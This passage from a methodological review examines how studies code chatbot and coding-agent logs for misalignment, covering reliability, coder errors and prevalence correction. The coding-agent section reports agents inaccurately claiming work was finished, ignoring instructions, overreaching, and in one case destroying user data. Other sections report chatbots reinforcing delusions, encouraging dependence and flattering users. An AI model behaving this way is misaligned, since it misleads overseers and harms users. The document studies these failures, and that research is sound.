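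Sheahan reports that the judges found some misalignments that users apparently couldn't perceive. But the judges were looking at conversations in which the user's mood had already worsened, perhaps for a different reason. The judge flagged the gift-card conversation, for example, because the messages the user wanted to send were full of distress. Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch", and the search would probably have missed the same request from a scammer who sounded cheerful.

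A search for mood changes misses problems that users never react to in the conversation. For example, someone may ask one question, believe the false answer and close the window. If the owner of the spreadsheet had given up on ChatGPT after losing the data, the conversation would have ended with a macro that looked fine.

Some users are upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A person may ask about funeral costs and only later mention that their father has died. Others become angry because the chatbot behaved well, such as by refusing to help them stalk someone or saying their business plan won't work. The judge is supposed to exclude these cases when it considers what caused the change, but Sheahan doesn't report how often it succeeds. The judge could be tested directly on conversations where experts had agreed that the distress came from elsewhere.

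Sheahan states that sentiment only guides the search and is "not treated as a goal or optimization target". This matters because a chatbot trained to keep users cheerful would learn to flatter them and avoid bad news. Mood could still influence training indirectly. If developers find most faults through unhappy users, they will tend to fix the faults that annoy users first and leave the ones users like. Adding a random sample of conversations in which moods stayed the same or improved would reduce this risk.

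### How clinicians graded ChatGPT's replies

Sheahan's post gives no figures for agreement between experts, but OpenAI had published some a few months earlier for replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies from different models as desirable or undesirable. OpenAI took the replies from conversations it had chosen because they were difficult.

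| Topic | Replies graded | Fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. It is hard to say how good that is, because OpenAI gives neither a kappa nor the share of replies the clinicians rejected. Kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they rejected half the replies, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected a fifth.

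Trained clinicians disagreed about roughly one reply in four, even on a simple choice between two options. This limits how closely a model coder can match their judgments, since it can't agree with all of them when they disagree with each other. The disagreement doesn't undermine the finding that GPT-5 improved, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two models rather than create one. It would be a more serious problem if the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

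OpenAI also reports much larger improvements measured by automated graders, but these shouldn't be confused with the clinicians' results. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on the mental health test rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August version was bound to score badly. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead.

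### How common distress is among ChatGPT users

The same October 2025 report estimates how many users show signs of distress.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

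The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000, those errors would account for half of the messages estimated to show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These percentages measure what users write, not how often ChatGPT fails them. The October report gives only relative changes for failures in ordinary use, a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. Williams and colleagues later published absolute rates for GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, their grader flagged 5.2 for mirroring or reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs and 32.1 for encouraging an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT.

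The 5.2 figure and the 10 messages in 100,000 that showed possible psychosis or mania come from different months and cover different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that ChatGPT mishandles half of those messages. For example, a reply can reinforce an isolated delusion in someone who shows no sign of either condition. To find the failure rate, OpenAI would have to count distressed messages and bad replies in the same conversations.

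## Coding-assistant sessions searched by the user's objections

Tang and colleagues studied programmers' sessions with AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands as well as write replies. They counted a misalignment only where the programmer visibly objected, which is firmer evidence of a fault than a worsening mood. They did not include values.

The study covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. Most of these sessions (14,789) are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and published alongside their code. The other 5,785 come from a collection of sessions whose developers opted into public logging, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In about 60% of all sessions, the developer worked with the agent inside a code editor. The rest took place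 on the command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks.

### The argument against coding values

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists six things an AI system could be aligned with, building on distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The table's last column adds what a coder would need to know to judge each one.

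| Goal | An aligned agent does | What a coder would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | The user's words |
| Intentions | What the user means | The user's words and later corrections |
| Preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | The user's choices, including those outside the chat |
| Desires | What the user would want if rational and informed | What a better-informed user would have chosen |
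| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | The user's circumstances |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as defined by individuals or society | Whose definition applies |

Tang and colleagues coded only instructions and intentions, explaining that judging the other four "would require evidence that chat logs cannot reliably support".

Suppose a developer accepts an agent's suggestion to skip the tests and release the software tonight. The log shows that he agreed, but an annotator could only guess whether he would have agreed if he had understood the risk, whether an early release was good for him, or whether he cares more about speed than reliability. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about clicks, which may neither benefit the person clicking nor reflect their values.

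But this argument applies only to an individual user's values. Shen and colleagues' definition also covers values defined by society, and a coder can compare a reply with a public standard without knowing what the user thinks. For example, the careers chatbot undermined truthfulness by giving the wrong opening hours, regardless of what that user cared about.

Tang and colleagues' results include misalignments of this kind. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check that a task was finished. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but the developer immediately hit a database error. Tang and colleagues call this "inaccurate self-reporting". Under the careers codebook, it would count as incorrectness.

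Intentions are also hidden, but the researchers infer them from what users object to. The same approach could work for some values, since a user who writes "don't patronise me" gives evidence of what they value. The exclusion therefore seems right for a study like the one of disempowerment in Claude conversations, which depends on what each user values, but it is too broad if applied to all values.

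Studies that use public standards have a different problem. Shen and colleagues concede that someone has to decide which values count and who chooses them, and coders may disagree about both. Tang and colleagues mostly avoid this by letting the developer judge alignment, but then an agent that carries out a harmful request, such as building an app that stores passwords unencrypted, counts as aligned because nobody in the conversation objects.

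### Extracting episodes and checking them again

GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a record for every breakdown it found. Each record describes what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer responded and what consequences the problem had, with quotations from numbered turns. The model was instructed to prefer precision to recall and to return nothing if no episode met the standard.

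The model nevertheless produced many false positives. When the researchers read 100 of its records, they found two recurring errors.

They call one of them "normative prior bias". The model criticised agents for falling short of its own standards of conduct, even when the developer was satisfied. For instance, it might record a misalignment because an agent edited a file without asking first, although the developer had not complained.

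The researchers call the other error "observational blind spots", meaning that the model blamed agents for things the log doesn't show. For example, an agent might say it will update a file, and the model might conclude that it never did because no update appears in the chat. But many coding tools display file changes outside the chat, so the update may well have happened. The researchers had also shortened long agent turns to save space, so they had to tell the checking model not to treat the resulting gaps as the agent's behaviour.

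To remove these errors, they gave each record to GPT-5.4 again, this time showing it only the description and its quotations. The model decided whether the quotations supported the claim. If they didn't, it chose one of eight reasons, such as that the developer had never made the reported complaint about the agent's style. This pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 records (53.9%).

This safeguard is useful, and studies of values could adopt it, because it stops the model from supporting a weak claim with vague evidence from elsewhere in the session. However, the model will also reject a genuine episode if the first pass chose the wrong quotations, and it can't recover an episode that the first pass missed.

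The check also applies the objection rule unevenly. It must reject claims about intentions, unrequested actions and working style if the quotations contain no objection, but it has no such rule for broken instructions. A record could therefore pass because the agent plainly disobeyed, even if the developer never complained. This may inflate the share of constraint violations, the most common type in the results.

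Normative prior bias also matters outside programming. This study uses the developer's opinion as the standard, so it can treat the model's own opinion as an error. When a study asks a model to find condescending or overoptimistic replies, the log contains no such standard, and the model's norms can affect the results unnoticed. The second pass would offer little protection, because any reader who shared those norms would agree that the quotation supports the claim. Researchers would need people to code the same replies separately, ideally people who disagree about what a good reply looks like.

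### What counts as an objection

The objection rule requires a judgement about the developer's message instead of the agent, which is usually easier but can still be difficult. In one published episode, a developer asked "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer asked "how do i navigate to the next page!?" Tang and colleagues count this as an objection, but it could also be a question about how the feature works.

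*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a later study that simulates users of coding agents, gives a more explicit rule. A message is pushback if the user is reacting against the agent's work or claims. Giving the next step, answering the agent's question, asking for an explanation or adding information the agent could not have had is not pushback. A question counts if the user is doubting the agent's choice or raising a case the answer doesn't cover. Coders might still disagree about the pagination example under this rule.

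Baumann and colleagues label some developers "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through a session. An agent that did exactly what such a user asked may still receive a message that looks like a correction.

The measured rate of pushback depends heavily on how it is defined. Baumann and colleagues find it in about half of all turns when they include interruptions, and the abstract of an earlier release of *SWE-chat* gives 44%. Tang and colleagues find 0.051 episodes per user turn in command-line sessions, most of which come from *SWE-chat*. One episode can contain several objections, and their extraction instructions ask only for problems that materially held the developer up. Even so, the more than eightfold gap suggests that the two teams are measuring rather different things. Much of the pushback Baumann and colleagues count is probably ordinary steering, since 87.5% of sessions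 scored by their model coder received at least 50 out of 100 for success.

Some evidence links users' objections to an agent's quality. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays coding tasks with simulated users and finds that better-performing agents receive far fewer corrections. But its simulated users can't edit files themselves, so they have fewer ways than real developers to deal with a bad result without objecting.

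Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses some faults more than others, since a developer can silently fix a small bug but is more likely to complain about an agent that ignores an instruction. In Baumann and colleagues' data, people deleted about 30% of the agents' code before saving the final version.

Users don't notice some other faults at all. Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where agents wrote virtually all the code, the code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. A developer who hasn't read the code is unlikely to object to a vulnerability in it. The share of such sessions more than doubled over the eight months of data, so a fall in objections could mean that agents improved or that people stopped checking.

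Some developers also complain more readily than others. Tang and colleagues found an episode in 51.9% of sessions when the previous session in the same repository had one, and in 33.6% when it did not. They take this to mean that problems persist until someone fixes the source, but a critical developer who objected in every session would produce the same pattern.

### Four questions about each episode

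GPT-5.4 also coded the 16,118 episodes by symptom (what the agent did wrong), cause, outcome and resolution. Two researchers developed the codes for symptoms and causes over three rounds, starting from 100 records. About 30% of episodes had more than one symptom.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | Ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list |
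| Misread intent | 26.95% | Building endless scrolling when the developer wanted pages |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | Claiming that a broken feature is finished |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Adding a test with the wrong expected answer |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | Blaming stored old files for an error in the current code |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Changing a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
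| Execution error | 2.87% | Using a command that the developer's system doesn't accept |

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes on the command line and 32.26% in code editors. Faulty implementation was less common on the command line (8.49%) than in code editors (22.89%). The two groups used different agents for different work, so the way people gave instructions may not explain the difference.

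The cause codes often don't explain why an episode happened. The most common, at 36.49%, is "instruction-following failure", which applies when an agent broke a clear instruction and nothing in the log explains why. It accounts for 73.68% of the causes of constraint violations, so it mostly restates the symptom. In another 26.85% of episodes, the model could not determine a cause. Leaving the cause open is sensible in these cases, because the log rarely contains the project files or test results needed to identify it.

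In 90.50% of episodes, the model recorded only wasted effort and lost trust. It recorded easily reversed damage in 8.44% and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07%). In one of the 11, an agent's repeated changes to a login system destroyed user data. The model coded this as a constraint violation, a code reserved for instructions the developer had stated literally. But it described the constraint as one the agent "should have" inferred, and the published quotations contain no earlier instruction.

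Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. They may be right, but the 91.49% figure is weak evidence, because searching for objections will turn up few problems that agents corrected unprompted.

The rate of misalignment per user turn fell over time, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting grew as shares of all misalignments. Part of the fall may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, which had a lower rate throughout. The rise in the share of inaccurate self-reporting was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two groups of sessions, but not within either group.

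### How well the pipeline performed

Two experts reviewed 200 records chosen at random from those kept after the second pass. Every quotation matched the original session word for word. The experts disagreed on only six records and, after discussion, judged 93% to be genuine misalignments. The 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 96%, so roughly 600 to 1,800 of the 16,118 episodes are probably false. This is one of the better precision checks in log research, but it does not measure how many of the 13,778 rejected records were genuine.

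To measure completeness, two annotators rated 30 sessions from 0 (the pipeline missed valid episodes) through 1 (partly complete) to 2 (it found them all). The average was 1.77. A session with nothing to find can score 2, so this average does not mean that recall was 89%. If no session scored 0, about seven of the 30 were incomplete. Between a third and a half of all sessions contain an episode, so if the 30 were a random sample, those seven could be half or more of the sessions that contained one.

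The coding of the four axes was less certain. Two researchers separately coded 100 records, then settled their disagreements to create a standard for testing the model. The outcome and resolution axes each have two parts. Outcome covers how severe any damage was and where it occurred, and resolution covers whether the problem was resolved and by whom.

| | Agreement between the researchers | Model's accuracy |
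|---|---|---|
| Symptom, cause and severity (average, calculated from the other rows) | about 0.71 | about 0.74 |
| Location of damage | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Whether resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Average of all six | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Another version of the paper gives averages of 0.78 for the researchers and 0.82 for the model. In both versions, the average makes the coding look better than it is. Few records involve damage or a visible resolution, so at the model's rates, only about nine of the 100 records each would have needed codes for where damage occurred and for who fixed the problem. These two rows count as much in the average as symptom or cause, which apply to every record.

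Cause and severity were the weakest parts, and the model's accuracy on severity was only 0.64, which undermines the 90.50% figure. If the 100 test records resembled the rest, the model labelled about 90 of them as involving only lost effort and trust. Since it matched the experts on just 64 records, the experts can have given that label to 74 at most. If the other records involved no loss at all, the reassuring conclusion would still hold. But they might have involved easily reversed damage, which would then be up to about three times as common as reported.

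In the pagination episode, for example, the model chose the label "effort and trust", which the codebook reserves for mistakes that the agent did not apply to the code. That label was wrong because the agent had built the scrolling page. The model correctly coded another agent's change to the format of some slides as reversible damage.

### Was percent agreement the right choice?

Tang and colleagues chose percent agreement over kappa because kappa is lower when codes are unevenly distributed. Severity and resolution status are both uneven, with about nine in ten episodes falling into a single category of each.

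But these are also the codes where chance inflates percent agreement. If both researchers had marked 90.67% of records "unknown" for resolution, as the model did, they would have agreed on 83% by chance. Their actual agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of about 0.53.

The argument also doesn't apply to every axis. No cause accounts for much more than a third of episodes, and chance agreement on cause would be only about 25%. Kappa would have worked normally for cause, which was one of the codes the coders found hardest. For symptoms, exact agreement is a strict test, because two researchers who share one label but differ on a second count as disagreeing. Krippendorff's alpha could have counted such cases as partial agreement.

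The researchers could have reported both measures for each axis, along with a table showing which codes the coders confused. For severity, that table would matter more than either coefficient because it would show whether the experts rated the damage as more or less severe than the model did.

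## How the coding schemes and their reliability compare

All six teams used logs to learn how chatbots treat people, but their methods differed at nearly every step. The table lists each team's choices and the main way it checked its coding.

| Study | Source of logs | Screening signal | Unit | Origin of codes | Coder | Reliability check | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers chatbot | Full log of one service | User disclosed a vulnerability | Output | Faults noticed in the log, grouped by value | Three people, one per output | Discussion until the team agreed | None |
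| Values in Claude's replies | Random sample from Claude.ai | Need for subjective judgement | Session | Labels invented by the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reviewers approved or rejected labels for 80 sessions | 98.8% approved |
| Disempowerment by Claude | Claude.ai | Not purely technical, factual or misuse | Session | A definition of disempowerment | Claude Opus 4.5 | One person rated 50 sessions on seven scales | 74% same level, 96% within one |
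| Users who reported harm | Donations from 19 users | Reported harm | Message | Reading of logs, psychiatric scales | Gemini 3 Flash | Three raters per message, 560 messages, half chosen from the model's flags | Kappa 0.57 |
| Mood changes in ChatGPT | Users who allow OpenAI to use their data | Worsening mood | Session | None (open diagnoses) | OpenAI reasoning models | Expert labels on an enriched test set | F1, used to rank three models |
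| Coding assistants | Sessions that developers made public | User's objection | Episode | 100 extracted episodes | GPT-5.4 | Two researchers' agreed labels for 100 episodes | 82% exact match on average |

These schemes would also treat the same output differently. Suppose a user asks whether to resign tonight, the chatbot answers "You're clearly right to go" and writes the resignation email, and the user thanks it. The careers coders would probably mark risk negligence. The model that coded Claude's values might label the answer "personal agency", which sounds like praise. In the disempowerment study, the session could count towards action distortion potential because the chatbot wrote the message for the user. Moore and colleagues' code for positive affirmation would also fit. OpenAI's search would miss the session because the user's mood didn't worsen, and under Tang and colleagues' rule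 it would contain no misalignment because the user didn't object. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of misalignment for the same log even if every coder applied their scheme without error.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The 98.8% for Claude's values is not directly comparable with the kappa of 0.57 in the delusion study, because the reviewers behind the 98.8% only judged whether the model's labels were acceptable. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much a reliability figure depends on the measure. In this example, a person and a model each rate the same 1,000 sessions on a four-level scale.

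| Person's rating | Model: none | Model: mild | Model: moderate | Model: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (700 sessions) | 640 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild (200) | 50 | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate (90) | 0 | 25 | 56 | 9 |
| Severe (10) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A team with these results could truthfully report that the model was within one level of the person every time, that it chose the same level 83% of the time, or that the two agreed on whether the case was severe in 98.9% of sessions. Kappa for the severe-or-not judgement is 0.59, but it would be about 0.79 if the team tested the same model on a sample in which half the sessions were severe. By the person's standard, 9 of the model's 17 "severe" ratings are wrong. A reviewer who only approved or rejected ratings might let most of those nine pass, because moderate and severe are neighbouring levels.

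The careers team's consensus has no place among these measures, because the coders talked until there was no disagreement left to count.

Reliability results depend as much on the test material as on the measure. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a model judge that rates the safety of simulated conversations. On conversations chosen for their clearly high or low risk, the judge's median score for telling the two apart was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On single exchanges, clinicians' ratings correlated with the automated ratings at 0.49. The lower figure is closer to what can be expected when coding ordinary logs, where few cases are clear.

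### Visible facts and inferences

Comparisons within one study are fairer, because the coders, the material and the measure stay the same. They suggest that people agree more when coding what a log plainly shows than when coding what they have to infer from it.

The two researchers on Tang and colleagues' team agreed in 92% of episodes on whether the session showed the problem being solved, but in only 71% on how severe the damage was and 65% on its cause. In the delusion study, the human raters' kappa was 0.93 for the code marking users who say they feel alone and 0.34 for the code marking users who mistake the chatbot for a sentient being. The loneliness code requires an explicit statement, while the sentience code requires raters to decide what the user believes.

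A user's intent is similarly hard to code. In one message, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife. The model coder marked this as discouraging violence against others, while Moore and colleagues later thought it was about self-harm. The message doesn't make clear whom the user might hurt.

The pattern in the raw percentages is weaker after correcting for chance agreement. The researchers then agreed no better on resolution than on cause, with a kappa of roughly 0.53 for each if they used the categories about as often as the model did. Agreement was still lowest on severity, where kappa would be about 0.25 if each researcher had put 74% of the episodes in the largest category and the rest in one other.

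Some codes are exceptions. Raters in the delusion study agreed almost perfectly on whether a chatbot had facilitated violence, even though that takes some judgement. They reached a kappa of only 0.40 on whether a user had expressed romantic interest, which I would expect to be clear from the wording. Each of these codes was tested on only 20 messages, so some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

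Small samples are a problem in the coding-assistant study too. The code for where damage occurred applied to only nine of the 100 test episodes, so Tang and colleagues enlarged that sample to 29. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy ran from 69% to 95%.

### Better codebooks or harder judgements?

Tang and colleagues think that cause and severity are intrinsically hard to judge, because both people and models often disagree about them. When GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 coded the same episodes, they agreed on 60% of causes and 68% of severity ratings, slightly less often than the two researchers did.

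Shared difficulty doesn't explain why the coding is difficult, though. To identify many causes, coders would need project files and test results, which a fuller log could supply but a codebook can't. The models' disagreements about severity were mostly over whether an episode had only wasted effort and reduced trust or had also caused easily reversible damage. A clearer rule might settle many of those cases, such as one that counts unwanted code as damage once the agent has added it to the project.

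Written rules can help screen out false positives. Tang and colleagues used definitions of eight common errors in their second pass, which removed poorly supported episodes. When they deleted these definitions and left only the general criterion, the share of episodes that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the newly accepted episodes and found that 27 were false positives.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health conversations, compared four prompt formats for its model judge. Asking about one criterion at a time gave more ratings with a clear majority than asking about several together, but the test used only eight conversations.

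The clinicians in that study had clear rules and practiced in two calibration rounds, rating 10 conversations and then another 20. Their ratings moved closer together, but some disagreements remained. *SAFE-Teen* reports that it was difficult to reach consensus on how to balance different approaches to safety.

The 27 clinicians who rated single exchanges in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* agreed even less. Their ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41. The intraclass correlation was 0.31, which means that an estimated 31% of the variation in ratings came from the items themselves and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise.

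The model judge agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, and the study concludes that its ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. The comparison with one clinician is fair, but a panel's average rating would be a tougher standard. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, the clinicians' reliability of 0.31 would rise to about 0.57 with a panel of three and 0.82 with a panel of ten.

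Better codebooks seem able to resolve much of the disagreement about what counts as an instance of a code. They help less with judgements about how much an instance matters, on which trained coders still differ after practice. A team can tell which problem it has by asking coders who disagreed to write down their reasons. The team should revise the definition if the coders read it differently. If they read it the same way but judged the chatbot's reply differently, another revision may only hide a real difference of opinion.

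### Raters from different groups

Some of these differences follow from who the raters are. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and any "yes" counted as an "unsafe" judgement from that rater.

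A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The unsafe rate for the same 350 conversations would therefore be 26 percentage points higher with expert labels than with crowd labels. A log study that reports a single unsafe rate is using one of these standards, even if it doesn't say so.

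Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters agreed within each racial or ethnic group. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and White raters did by two others. Agreement within a group doesn't show that the group judges conversations differently from others, because two groups could have equally high internal agreement and reach the same judgments.

Ratings of generated images give clearer evidence that different groups of raters reach different verdicts. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), women flagged 9 to 14 more image-and-prompt pairs than men for every type of violation, and they also flagged most of what the men flagged, which suggests a stricter threshold. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 pairs that other groups had marked safe, which suggests that they noticed something the others missed or didn't mind. Calibrating raters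 to a common standard could reduce differences in strictness, but it could also remove disagreements that show what some groups notice or object to.

Recruiting raters of different races, ages and genders may not be enough to capture the differences that affect ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a dataset of 107,620 online comments, and the researchers who built that dataset found that religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on toxicity ratings. The DICES researchers didn't recruit by religion or sexuality. Differences between raters of images and comments may be larger or smaller in chat logs, but it would be surprising if they disappeared.

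Who does the coding matters for codes such as condescension or tactlessness, which depend on how a reply comes across. The seven people who checked the coding in the delusion study were all co-authors who knew the codebook. They probably agreed more than outsiders using the same codebook would, and their agreement can't show how people unlike them would read the same messages.

### Asking users about their own values

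*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) relied on users to judge what a language model inferred about their values. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. A language model then extracted the topics and values that seemed to matter to each person, tried to answer questions as that person would, and explained its conclusions. The participants judged the results in two-hour interviews.

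Thirteen of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. As a more independent check, participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, and the model predicted their answers. The predictions matched moderately well overall, but the model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

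A coder with those biases would distort any study of what users want. It might record harm to a user's autonomy when the user was happy to follow family custom. Participants' approval alone wouldn't have revealed the bias, and Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a model's explanation of its own conclusions. Participants did object when the model gave too much weight to things they happened to have said or missed cultural nuance. The first objection applies to every log study that codes users' values, since a log contains only what people chose to type.

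These results partly support Tang and colleagues' decision to leave values out. A month of messages gives some evidence of a person's values, but most sessions in a log are far shorter.

### How coder errors distort prevalence

Coders' mistakes don't cancel out when the thing they are looking for is rare. A model coder's flags include the real cases it finds and the harmless items it flags by mistake:

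observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the coder correctly leaves unflagged. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a model flags 0.30% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.90. If its specificity is 0.999, the true rate is about 0.22%. If its specificity is 0.997, which adds only two false alarms per 1,000 harmless outputs, the true rate is zero because false alarms account for every flag.

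Measuring specificity that precisely requires a very large test. One false alarm among 1,000 harmless outputs would give a 95% confidence interval from about 99.4% to just under 100%, which includes both values in the example. With ten false alarms among 10,000, it would narrow to about 99.82% to 99.95%.

It is much cheaper to read the flagged items from the log itself and measure precision. The correction then becomes:

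true rate = observed rate × precision / recall

If readers confirmed 133 of 200 flagged outputs in the invented example, the true rate would again be about 0.22%, with an interval of 0.20% to 0.24% if we ignore uncertainty about recall.

In the disempowerment study, a false-alarm rate of 0.076% would be enough to explain every session that the coder rated severe for reality distortion potential. If the coder made no mistakes in a test on 50 harmless sessions, that would show only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 6%.

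A correction also has to use the error rates for the specific code. Across all 28 codes, the model had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88% on the randomly drawn messages in Moore and colleagues' test. The model flagged 3.6% of chatbot messages for claiming that others admire the user, and applying those average figures would give a true rate of about minus 13%. A rate can't be negative, so the model must make far fewer false alarms on some codes than on others, and its average error rates can't be used to correct any single code.

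Combining codes makes false alarms more common. If a coder answers 16 questions about each harmless output, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each, it will flag about 15% of those outputs for something. The same can happen with broad categories such as "sycophancy", which combines several codes in the delusion study.

The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. When experts and ordinary raters differ as much as they do in DICES, a study can correct its rate towards either group's labels, but the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

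### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Coder errors can also create or hide differences between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science datasets with 18 language models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels.

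The most capable models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Guessing "no difference" half the time and a random direction otherwise would be wrong 62.5% of the time. All three figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones.

A dishonest researcher could produce many more errors by choosing among the tested models and prompts. In this way, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. These findings are compatible because no style of prompt was reliably safer than another, but different wording could still change an individual result.

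The study is a limited guide to current log research. Its models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. The study also counted a result as wrong if it crossed the threshold for statistical significance, even if the estimated difference had barely changed, and error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold. However, the researchers removed items on which the human coders disagreed. Studies of values can't do that without discarding much of their material, so their risk of error may be greater.

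Removing disputed items also weakens the evidence that models were no safer to use as coders on tasks where human coders agreed more. After the removal, human coders agreed almost perfectly on many of the tasks, so there was little variation to compare. The finding is still a reason to test a model coder directly, even when people apply the codebook consistently.

Tang and colleagues tested their pipeline by running it again on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 valid episodes where GPT-5.4 had found 340. The main conclusions held with both models. When they kept GPT-5.4 but asked about each part of an episode in a separate prompt, the labels for whether the problem was resolved matched the old ones in 95% of episodes, but the labels for its cause matched in only 61%. Splitting up the questions changed the cause label about as often as switching models did.

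Large differences seem likely to appear whichever coder is used. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* reports that its conclusions depended very little on which model did the judging, and Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of error falls as the real difference grows. Small differences call for more caution. For example, the increase in the share of inaccurate self-reporting by coding agents was statistically significant only when the researchers combined both groups of sessions, so another model coder might easily fail to find it.

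Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose and register their model and prompt before the analysis, and report every combination they tried. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Relying on 100 human labels suits common codes, but a random sample of that size would probably include no cases of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

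### Checks that a log study can report

Almost all of the six studies would benefit most from a random sample that two or more people coded separately before discussing it. Ideally, these coders would not have written the codebook, and the report would describe who they were. The report should also give the number of items that both coders flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged, so that readers can calculate any agreement coefficient. If a code is too rare for a random sample, the team can add a sample enriched with likely cases, as long as it reports the two separately. Moore and colleagues did this in their appendix.

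Studies should also report reliability for each code, along with the number of cases. An average can hide a code with low reliability, and even a perfect score would mean little if it were based on nine episodes.

Missed cases are the hardest to estimate. Suppose someone read 1,000 random user messages that the model had not flagged for suicidal thoughts and found no suicidal thoughts in them. If about half the messages in the delusion study came from users, there could still be nearly 600 missed cases, compared with the 69 the researchers confirmed. Reading near misses would be more productive. The cut-off for this code was nine out of ten, so the researchers could have read all the messages that scored between five and eight. They could also have searched for euphemisms or read whatever a second model flagged. Some cases could still escape all of these methods, so the study would still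 have to report its count as a minimum.

For serious and rare codes, people should read every flagged item before a rate is published. This is feasible even for companies that don't let researchers read ordinary conversations. In the disempowerment study, the researchers could have read the flagged sessions among those that users had submitted as feedback. If severe reality distortion potential was as common there as in the main sample, about 430 of those sessions would have been flagged for it.

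## What logs show that red-teaming misses, and the reverse

Even a perfectly coded log can only show failures that have already reached users. Red-teaming can find some failures before release, but testers have to think of the behaviour first.

### Human testers

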